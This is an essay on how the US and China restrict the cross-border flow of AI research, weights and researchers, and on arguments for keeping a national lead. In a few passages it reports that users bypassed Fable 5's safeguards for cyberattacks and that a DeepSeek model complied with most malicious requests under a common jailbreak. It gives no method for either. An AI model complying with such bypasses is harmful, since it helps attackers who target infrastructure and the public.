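# Restricting the international sharing of AGI research: effects on the pace of progress and on safety coordination

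## What AI research consists of and how its transfer abroad can be restricted

Governments restrict the international sharing of AI research by limiting which AI models, and how much of the knowledge behind them, reach other countries. They have long placed such limits on weapons designs, encryption and advanced manufacturing. The United States and China now apply them to AI because officials in both countries regard the most capable systems as a source of national power. Supporters want to keep rivals from catching up or to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Critics doubt that the limits hold for long, and expect them to slow research and worsen relations between states that will need to cooperate on safety.

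### AGI and frontier developers

The dispute stems from the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes defining it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured by a score from 0 to 100 percent on the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

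Under an order of September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the official meaning is far wider. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order's drafters reused the statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it includes spam filters.

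A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. RAND, an American research organisation, similarly defined frontier models in its 2024 study of model security as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. Legislators need criteria that companies can check. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later modifications, and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The California Department of Technology must reconsider these definitions every year because a fixed number of operations goes out of date.

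Frontier developers do two kinds of research. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended, test them for dangers and prevent their misuse. The two overlap, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

### What can cross a border

A hypothetical case illustrates the choices. Five researchers at an American company, including a Chinese citizen on a work visa and a French citizen, find a training method that reaches a given level of performance with half the usual computing power. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between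 2012 and 2023, so the team's discovery is equal to about eight months of ordinary progress.

The method can leave the country in several forms, which differ in how easy they are to copy and whether they can be taken back.

| What crosses | Ease of copying | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Instant, for anyone | None |
| Unpublished know-how | Minutes for a simple idea, years for a craft | None, though it loses value as the field moves on |
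| Model weights | A file copy, at almost no cost | None once outsiders hold the file |
| Use of a model over the internet | The user receives answers, not the model | Partial: the developer can close an account but cannot recall the answers |
| People | They can teach others what they know | Partial: a state can refuse a visa but cannot erase a memory |
| Chips | Very hard without an advanced factory | Partial: the seller can stop further supplies and servicing |

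The difficult category is know-how, meaning the algorithms, training recipes and unwritten experience that a developer needs to build a model, as distinct from the finished model. A panel of American scientists and officials held in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, that know-how rarely passes in writing or in a brief conversation, and that newcomers acquire it through long, hands-on work beside people who have it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come close to the opposite view, writing that some AI insights fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

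The two accounts probably describe different kinds of knowledge. The Corson panel had microelectronics in mind, where the "recipe" is a long series of practical steps in a factory. An AI method may be a single change that a competent rival can try the same day, because it already has everything else it needs. Making that change work in a very large training run may take practical know-how that spreads more slowly. The balance between the two matters for policy, because rules about who joins a project can protect know-how but do little to contain an idea that someone can pass on in conversation.

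Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. A developer can keep them on a few guarded servers, which makes them easier to protect than know-how spread across laptops, chat messages and people's memories. Some developers instead publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they cannot undo the release. Scientists from several countries warn in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that after such a release the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Weights can also reveal part of the method used to produce them.

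A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can keep the weights in its own country. It can also watch for abuse and cut a customer off, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that some forms of misuse are hard to detect. Customers can also use distillation, which is training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. A foreign company that distilled the team's model would gain some of its abilities without learning the method.

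Chips are the only physical objects in the table, so customs officers can inspect them and exporters can count them. They are included for comparison.

### The legal tools

The Corson panel's list of ways the US government can restrict scientific communication is still useful. The strictest is classification, which limits access to people with authorisation. The government can ordinarily classify only information it owns, pays for or controls. The Defense Department could classify the method if it had funded the team, but if the company had used its own money, the government would usually need another way to restrict it. Nuclear weapons information is a special case with its own statute.

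Export controls are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or require a licence to do so. The State Department controls exports of arms, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, knowledge counts as released when a foreigner reads it, hears it or learns it by inspecting something. An email describing a method to a company's Paris office is therefore an export. Whether it needs a licence depends on the destination country and on whether the control list covers the method.

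Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The law treats it as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so explaining the method to the Chinese and French colleagues counts as sending it to China and France. The rule does not cover foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. It also does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, so a colleague might be allowed to run the software but not to read its source code. The rule works better for a factory that keeps its blueprints in a safe than for this team, whose foreign members helped to find the method and discuss it every day.

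Yet the company could post the whole method on the internet, where anyone in China could read it, without the licence that a private conversation may need. BIS has no jurisdiction over technology that is available to the public without limits on passing it on, and the exemption also covers manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers. The practical reason, according to the Corson panel, is that anything freely available in the United States is also available abroad. The Constitution also limits the government's power to stop Americans from publishing. However, BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as published files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

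The government can restrict people through visa and employment rules, by refusing a visa, attaching conditions to it, or keeping citizens of named countries off particular projects. The panel opposed closing classrooms or buildings to foreigners because it thought the danger came from a visitor's long immersion in a research programme, not from casual observation. Had such a rule kept the Chinese researcher off the team, it would have closed one route by which the method could be transferred, but it might also have prevented the discovery.

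Through the terms of a grant or contract, a funding agency may ask to see manuscripts before publication or limit participation to certain nationalities. For the rare projects that were sensitive but did not merit classification, the panel proposed giving the agency 60 days to seek changes, but no power to order them. It also described a voluntary arrangement under which the National Security Agency reviewed papers on cryptography, but doubted that other fields could copy it.

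The last tool is the patent secrecy order, which the government can issue under the Invention Secrecy Act to keep an application from public view. A published patent discloses the invention to the world and takes it outside the export rules. The team's company can avoid both publication and a secrecy order by never applying for a patent.

Once the company builds the method into a model, the government has to decide whether to control the weights separately, because people abroad who obtain them can benefit from the method without having it explained. Offering the model as a service is even harder to cover. Export rules of this kind govern transfers of technology and software, and a customer who types questions and reads answers receives neither the code nor the weights.

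### The fundamental research exclusion

The largest gap in American export controls is the fundamental research exclusion, which deliberately requires no license for research that its authors intend to publish. The reasoning for the exclusion comes from the Corson report, which the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored because they feared that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American science.

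The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology. But among the seriously damaging cases it examined, it found no documented example that came directly from open scientific communication. Equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade had done more harm. These findings apply to universities in the early 1980s, and the panel warned that this could change as campus research moved closer to production.

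The National Academies panel also argued that secrecy harms the country that imposes it. Open publication exposes errors to the best critics anywhere and lets researchers build on the newest results, while restrictions discourage good scientists and students from working in the restricted fields. The panel cited the transistor as an example, saying that the free circulation of knowledge about it in the early 1950s greatly boosted the American electronics and computer industries. The panel did not expect secrets to last either, since "the most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence". In the invented case, every rival who saw how cheap the model was to train would learn that a cheaper method exists and is worth looking for. The panel called its alternative "security by accomplishment", meaning that a country stays safe by inventing faster than others can copy.

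It did not want everything open. It would have allowed restrictions on university research that passed four tests together:

- The field is developing rapidly, and the path from science to application is short. AI passes easily.
- The technology has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques. A training method is a production technique.
- Its transfer would give the rival a significant military benefit soon. For a general-purpose training method this is arguable.
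- The United States is the only source, or shares the technology only with friendly countries whose controls are as secure. If a Chinese laboratory would find the method within months, the case for restriction fails here.

President Reagan turned much of this into policy on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control of federally funded work, agencies were to use classification and decide whether it was needed before awarding the money. Universities were relieved, but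 *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive explicitly allows restrictions provided in "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control law rests on statutes.

The directive covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories, but much frontier AI research is neither federally funded nor academic. The exclusion in the export rules is broader and can also cover a company's work, provided that the researchers are free to publish it and intend to. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that a journal need not accept the paper. Agreeing to a restriction ends the exclusion. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, warns its staff that they lose it if they give a sponsor the right to approve publication or accept limits on the citizenship of the team. A clause in a grant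 can therefore make the research subject to the export rules again, at least until the restriction lapses.

*Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes recent requirements on research security and foreign ties as weakening the fundamental research exclusion, mainly because of concern about China.

### Company secrecy and state restriction

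Frontier developers keep much of their know-how secret without any government order. A company hides its methods from all competitors, domestic and foreign, and can publish or sell them whenever that becomes more profitable. A US government restriction on transfers abroad lets the company share its methods with a domestic competitor, provided the people there are American. However, it binds the company even when a foreign sale would be profitable, and breaking it is an offence.

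Company secrecy and state control are nevertheless connected. BIS treats a research result as subject to export rules once a company decides to keep it proprietary, so greater secrecy expands what the state can control. Strong secrecy may also require the state's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that a developer could need isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on where its researchers travel to protect its insights from the most capable foreign intelligence services. Companies can also keep some safety information secret, since California's law lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety plans it requires them to publish.

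### The effects at issue

If the US government did keep the team's method at home, the most direct effect would be on the pace of progress. Chinese developers would need twice the computing power for the same result until they found the method or something as good, and American developers would lose any improvements foreign researchers might have made to it. The lead (how far one country's best AI is ahead of a rival's) might grow by some months. Those months would matter more under recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, because a small advantage could then widen instead of closing.

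Second, the restriction would affect the risk of a race, in which each side moves faster or takes more risk because it fears losing. A longer lead might give the American developers time to be careful, or might convince the Chinese government that it had to catch up whatever the expense or risk. The restriction could also change the chance of safety coordination, meaning exchange or agreement between states on testing, incidents, standards or limits for advanced AI. That chance depends partly on whether researchers in the two countries are still allowed to talk to each other, and partly on whether either government has something the other wants enough to bargain for.

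## American and Chinese controls on AI models and know-how

The United States has written one export rule specifically for model weights, but exporters never had to comply with it. Since then, American officials have used general export law, which lets them restrict a single company's model by letter. China has instead drafted a public list of AI technologies with numerical thresholds. The list is not final, but since October 2026 Chinese companies have had to register before exporting anything on it.

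### Model weights in American law

BIS published the weights rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of a regulation on chips called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, which covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in a small group of close allies.

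BIS exempted all open-weight models from its controls. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it, because a licence cannot protect abilities that anyone can download. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

As with the method itself, the five researchers' company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online.

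On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the Framework and not enforce it. BIS said the Framework burdened American companies and offended countries it ranked below the closest allies. Those objections were mainly about chips, but the decision also dropped the control on model weights. BIS can still require a licence to export weights to a blacklisted recipient or for a forbidden military use, as it can for almost any American technology.

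### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most foreign users access leading American models over the internet, without handling the weights. In June 2026, the US government used export controls against this access for the first time.

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show certain advanced models to the government before release. The review is voluntary and can last up to 30 days, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The government keeps the threshold for covered models classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security institute RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to models under published legal powers.

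Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 on 9 June after giving the government an early look. Fable 5 was essentially the company's Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for public use. Reports soon followed that users could bypass the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models within 90 minutes for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

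Lutnick based the order on a concern for "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to identify and control such technologies. The order resembles an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one exporter that a named product now needs a licence, without publishing a rule or inviting public comment. Nvidia had received such letters about its chips.

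Applying this power to an online service was legally doubtful, because BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so its dispute produced no ruling on this question. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government.

Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it responded to the order by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Of the five researchers in the example, the order covered only the Chinese and French colleagues, but all five would have lost access to the models.

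RUSI objected on security grounds as well as political ones, arguing that outside testers need more access as models improve because they help developers find the weaknesses that prompted the order. It also argued that a fixation on the most advanced closed models draws attention away from basic defences and from what a skilled operator can do with an ordinary model. Its example was a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and custom tools to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The example is weaker than it looks, because the model was Anthropic's Claude and the order was meant to keep foreign attackers away from American models.

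On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The settlement covered only those two, so BIS could send a similar letter about any developer's next model. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If this allows Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, a second order would affect American users much less, and officials might find it easier to issue.

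The government has also influenced releases without issuing an order. HSF Kramer cites reports that officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

### Foreign staff and universities

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by the news site The Information that American officials had suggested a much broader restriction on people, barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

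The policy that did emerge, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, is milder. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting staff. Vetting under the memorandum is therefore voluntary for companies, and the older deemed-export rule remains in place.

That rule can delay the people it applies to. BIS allows nationals of partner countries to receive some controlled technology without a licence, but it has no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. If the five researchers' method were on the control list, their company would have to apply for a licence for the Chinese colleague, attach a résumé and keep that person away from the work until BIS decided, while the French colleague might not need a licence.

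A safety tester who asks an unreleased model about biological weapons or cyberattacks may receive an answer that is controlled information, even if the model itself is not controlled. If the answer falls under the arms-export rules, the US government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that companies may have to keep some foreign staff out of such tests, but argues against barring them from models in general. It cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

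Its alternative is to match the check to the job. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government blacklists. Those who query unreleased models would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy the weights would face the most rigorous checks. California law complicates this because an employer that commissions an outside investigation must tell the employee and offer a copy of the report. A counterintelligence report loses much of its value if the suspect can read it. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation.

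As Mayer Brown observed, the fundamental research exclusion remains the formal policy in universities, but surrounding conditions put pressure on it. In August 2026 the Defense Department told 30 universities to audit all their work with organisations on its "1286 list", according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *Weekly Bulletin on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026). The list, named after a section of a 2018 defence act, contains foreign institutions that the department associates with improper technology transfer. An audit gives a university a reason to avoid Chinese partners even where the law allows them, though it does not make an open project subject to export control.

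Members of Congress have proposed banning such partnerships outright. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would bar Americans from AI research with Chinese entities and ban trade in AI technology with China. The SAFE Research Act would deny federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with institutions in China and other countries it treats as hostile. The House added the SAFE Research Act to its annual defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text that December. Neither proposal had become law by the end of 2025.

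### Distillation

Export law is poorly suited to controlling distillation, because most of the answers a customer collects are harmless individually. A Just Security article argues that some outputs qualify as controlled technology, but this depends on the content of each answer. An answer about missile guidance might need a licence, while a million answers about algebra and programming would not, even though they would be far more useful for training a rival model.

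AI companies' own restrictions have been in place the longest. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and neither offers its service in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, and gave distillation as one of its reasons. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since September 2024, partly for competitive reasons, because competitors can train a model more effectively on full reasoning than on answers alone.

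These are contract terms and technical obstacles. A company can close an account that breaks the terms, but it is unlikely to be able to enforce them against an anonymous buyer in another country. An order like the one of June 2026 would make the same queries an offence, but it would also shut out every other foreign customer.

### How far the Constitution lets the government stop publication

The American government has much more power over private transfers than over publication. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison after a jury convicted him in 2008 of breaking arms-export rules. He had let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011.

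If the government had tried to stop Roth from publishing a paper, it would have had to overcome the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance, than of any other form of censorship. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

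A training method that halves computing costs would probably fail that test, because harm would come only after a foreign laboratory had reproduced the method, trained a model and used it for something dangerous. Working instructions for disabling a power grid would come closer to meeting it. The government's best precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The judge could rely on a statute written for nuclear secrets, and AI has no equivalent. The government also dropped the case before a higher court ruled.

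A licensing system for AI papers would also face an obstacle in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and must go to court to keep a ban in place. Under export licensing, however, the exporter waits for officials, and Congress has exempted their decisions from most of the ordinary court review of government agencies.

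Model weights are less certain to count as speech. In the Bernstein encryption case, an appeals panel treated source code as protected speech partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights that way. The government could argue that weights are a working machine in the form of a file, while a developer could reply that other scientists need them to study the model. If judges decided that a rule targeted what the weights do rather than any idea they express, the government would have to show only an important interest and a restriction not much broader than necessary. Weights are therefore probably easier to restrict than anything else a developer might publish.

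The government can also restrict publication by agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, even though the government did not claim that his book contained classified information. If the five researchers had signed such a promise in return for security clearances, the government could stop them from publishing their method without any new law.

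Foreigners living in the United States can claim First Amendment rights, but those abroad generally cannot. The June order therefore raised a harder constitutional question by covering Anthropic's foreign employees in California than by cutting off a customer in Paris.

### China's draft catalogue

China has revised its public catalogue of controlled technologies several times since 2001. As CSET explains, one part lists technologies that nobody may export, and a longer part lists those whose export the state restricts. In 2020 the government added algorithms for personalised recommendations, which gave it a say over any sale of the video app TikTok.

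The draft of 16 October 2026 would extend the controls much further into AI. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry jointly proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence.

The AI bans mainly cover technology that involves sensitive data or sensitive uses. According to *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), they apply to models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and then offered as a service. They also apply to high-performing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Technology Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026) also lists technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. AI that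 helps find software flaws would need a licence instead, presumably because defenders use it too.

For large models, the draft would require a licence if any one of these conditions holds:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure in the abandoned American rule.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

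Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would need a licence regardless of size. Agents have separate thresholds, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once, or using at least 200 outside tools and choosing the right one 90 percent of the time.

Several leading Chinese models would qualify. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the top ten.

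What a developer does with such a model matters as much as its size. A Chinese company may let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface without a licence, because the technology stays in China. Installing the model abroad counts as an export, although a company can obtain an automatic licence to run it on its own overseas cloud. China would still allow a form of access that the American government blocked in June.

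The draft excludes technology that papers or open releases have already made public, but a new open release of a listed technology would need an automatic licence. The ministry says it will grant this licence almost as soon as a company applies. A Chinese developer of a top-ten model would therefore have to notify the ministry before releasing its weights, whereas an American developer can post weights without asking anyone. The ministry could later replace the automatic licence with a real review if it became less supportive of open releases.

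Part of this system has been operating since 16 October. Companies must now register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or transfer control of its owner to a foreigner. They must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed, and the requirement also covers unfinished deals. Yuyuan Tantian's *What China's "AI Ban" Is About* (2026), from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and gone on to complete open releases and overseas licensing. This suggests that registration has not stopped releases so far, but two cases from a state-linked source are weak evidence of how it will work in a dispute.

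The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the bans and licences are still proposals, and registration continues.

The ministry says that the AI entries are needed to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that they target no particular country. The ban on malicious code fits that explanation well, but other parts look more like protection of an industrial lead. Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Propose to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026), which reprints the ministry's full answers, quotes a spokesperson promising to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That rule fits a commercial aim better than a safety one, because an outdated technology loses its commercial value but can still be dangerous. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in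 AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), trade professor Cui Fan says that the revisions help to keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

### Chinese limits on travel and foreign takeovers

China's limits on travel by AI researchers and entrepreneurs are informal and harder to document. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might disclose secrets or be detained. In March, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek had restricted the travel of some employees and that some had handed in their passports. Neither report cites a published rule, so outsiders cannot tell how many researchers these limits cover or whether they still apply.

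The record on foreign takeovers is much clearer. Manus, a start-up that launched a widely noticed AI agent in the spring of 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and on 27 April 2026 China prohibited the purchase under its investment security review. Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal and would continue as an independent company.

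It was the first ban that China had disclosed under this review. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), officials looked past the company's legal address and examined where the technology came from and how it had moved offshore. Moving a company to Singapore therefore no longer guarantees that its Chinese-made AI is outside Beijing's control. New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, and the draft catalogue would also require a licence when control of a listed technology passes to a foreigner. The United States has long screened foreign acquisitions of American companies through its Committee on Foreign Investment.

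### The two systems compared

| Object | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights sent privately | BIS withdrew its AI-specific rule in May 2025; general export law and letters to single companies remain | Registration now; the draft would add a licence above any one of three thresholds, and a ban for models trained on core data |
| Open release and papers | No licence for published work; the Constitution limits any ban | Draft excludes what is already public; new open releases of listed technology need an automatic licence |
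| Use over the internet | Normally free; barred to foreigners for two models from 12 to 30 June 2026 | Outside the draft's controls on large models |
| Unpublished know-how | Licence only if the control list covers it; sharing with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export | Registration when a company sells or licenses listed technology abroad |
| Distillation | Company terms and account closures; export law reaches some individual outputs | Foreigners may use Chinese models online, subject to company terms |
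| Researchers | Deemed-export licences; voluntary government help with vetting | Reported travel warnings and passport restrictions, without a published rule |
| Joint research | Lawful in general; bills to bar it or cut its funding had not passed by the end of 2025 | Draft offers automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources |
| Foreign takeovers | Case-by-case security review | Case-by-case security review, which blocked Meta's purchase of Manus |

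## The case for restricting research to protect a national lead

Many supporters of restricting research want their own country to reach AGI first and to keep what it learns from rivals until then. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories guarded their methods so poorly that they were in effect handing them to China, and that safety might depend on whether the American lead was two years or two months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related case for export controls in the 2025 Wall Street Journal op-ed *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, and he and his company have since become the view's best-known advocates.

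### What a state gains by withholding

The most obvious gain from a national lead is military and economic power. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei pictures a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research, intelligence work and general science. He expects such AI to be "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation", and thinks a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

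Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures, adds that a lead can reinforce itself. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments, find better algorithms, and then use its models to help build their successors.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that "lead" is a vague word. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and a model's high test scores do not by themselves give a country drones. Bauschard thinks the gap that matters is a specific one, such as an ability to attack the other side's weapons systems that the other side cannot detect or counter. This is a good objection to the swordsmen comparison, but it has less force in cyberattack, where a model can do damage without a factory. Anthropic gives a cyberattack example, saying that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build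 a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and chains them together, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

Anthropic puts chips ahead of research in its requests to government. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools for making them the most important factor that policy can control. But know-how is more valuable to whoever is short of chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. If only American developers had the five researchers' method, which halves the computing power a model needs, their effective advantage would be about eighteen to one. A leak to China would bring it back to about nine to one, the same effect as doubling China's supply of chips.

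Anthropic nevertheless asks for less than this reasoning would justify. Its May paper recommends closing loopholes in the chip controls, punishing distillation and promoting American AI abroad, but it doesn't propose any limit on scientific papers.

A state may also withhold research to keep dangerous abilities from hostile users. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes two ways Chinese AI could harm the United States. It was written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. First, the Chinese state can use the systems itself, because a 2017 law requires every organisation to assist its intelligence services. Second, the systems can spread without any decision by the state, because Chinese developers often release their weights and charge little for access. Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious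 instructions than agents built on American models. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model from May 2025 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

Together these findings suggest how an American method could reach a terrorist group that no American company would serve. A Chinese developer could learn the method, use it to train a stronger model and publish the weights, and the group could then remove any remaining safeguards. Withholding the method would delay this, but only until someone else found an equivalent.

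Remler's report is weaker support for a policy built around the lead. He wants officials to measure what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, because a system that can run a cyber campaign on its own is a threat "regardless of whether an American system is better". He thinks rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. His six recommendations are mainly about gathering information, and a government could adopt them all without restricting any American research. For example, the Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese release, and the State Department would hold monthly meetings with allies.

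Supporters also expect a lead to bring bargaining power. Anthropic holds that safety talks with China are likely to go best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". Amodei would use the advantage to build a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to everyone else. Countries outside the coalition could join by meeting its standards, so exclusion would give them a reason to change.

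This could work on a middle-sized country that wants American technology. It seems less likely to work on China, because one of the standards is a ban on AI-powered repression, and Remler describes political control as non-negotiable for the Communist Party. A lead is also useful in bargaining only if its holder might trade some of it away, and a government that considers its lead essential to national survival has little to offer in return for Chinese concessions.

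### Why each side may withhold when both would gain from sharing

Even a government that wanted to exchange research would have to worry that its rival would take what it was given and return nothing. A small calculation shows why this worry is hard to remove. Suppose the United States and China each have one useful discovery, and each discovery is worth 1 point to any country that has it. A country that is ahead by one discovery gains another point, and the other country loses a point. Each cell below gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

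| | China shares | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **United States withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both countries share, each has two discoveries and neither is ahead. If only the United States shares, China gets 3 points because it has both discoveries and the lead. The United States has only its own discovery and loses a point for being behind.

If China shares, the United States gets 3 points by withholding and 2 by sharing. If China withholds, the United States gets 1 point by withholding and none by sharing. Withholding is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both withhold and get 1 point each when they could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Any bonus for being ahead, however small, makes withholding the better choice. A country would lose nothing by sharing only if it placed no value on its relative position.

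In ordinary diplomacy, states escape such dilemmas by dealing with each other repeatedly. Each side keeps its word because the other could otherwise stop cooperating. This works poorly for AI know-how because neither government can prove that its developers have handed over everything they know, which makes cheating hard to spot. And if either side believes that recursive self-improvement will soon make one country's lead permanent, the threat of ending future exchanges no longer deters cheating. The table also leaves out the danger of accidents, which formal models of AI races include.

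The evidence so far doesn't show whether China would share research in return. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, while China's commerce ministry calls American accusations of large-scale distillation groundless. Chinese developers have also shared a great deal. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Anthropic, which doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, replies that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private.

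### A lead as time for caution

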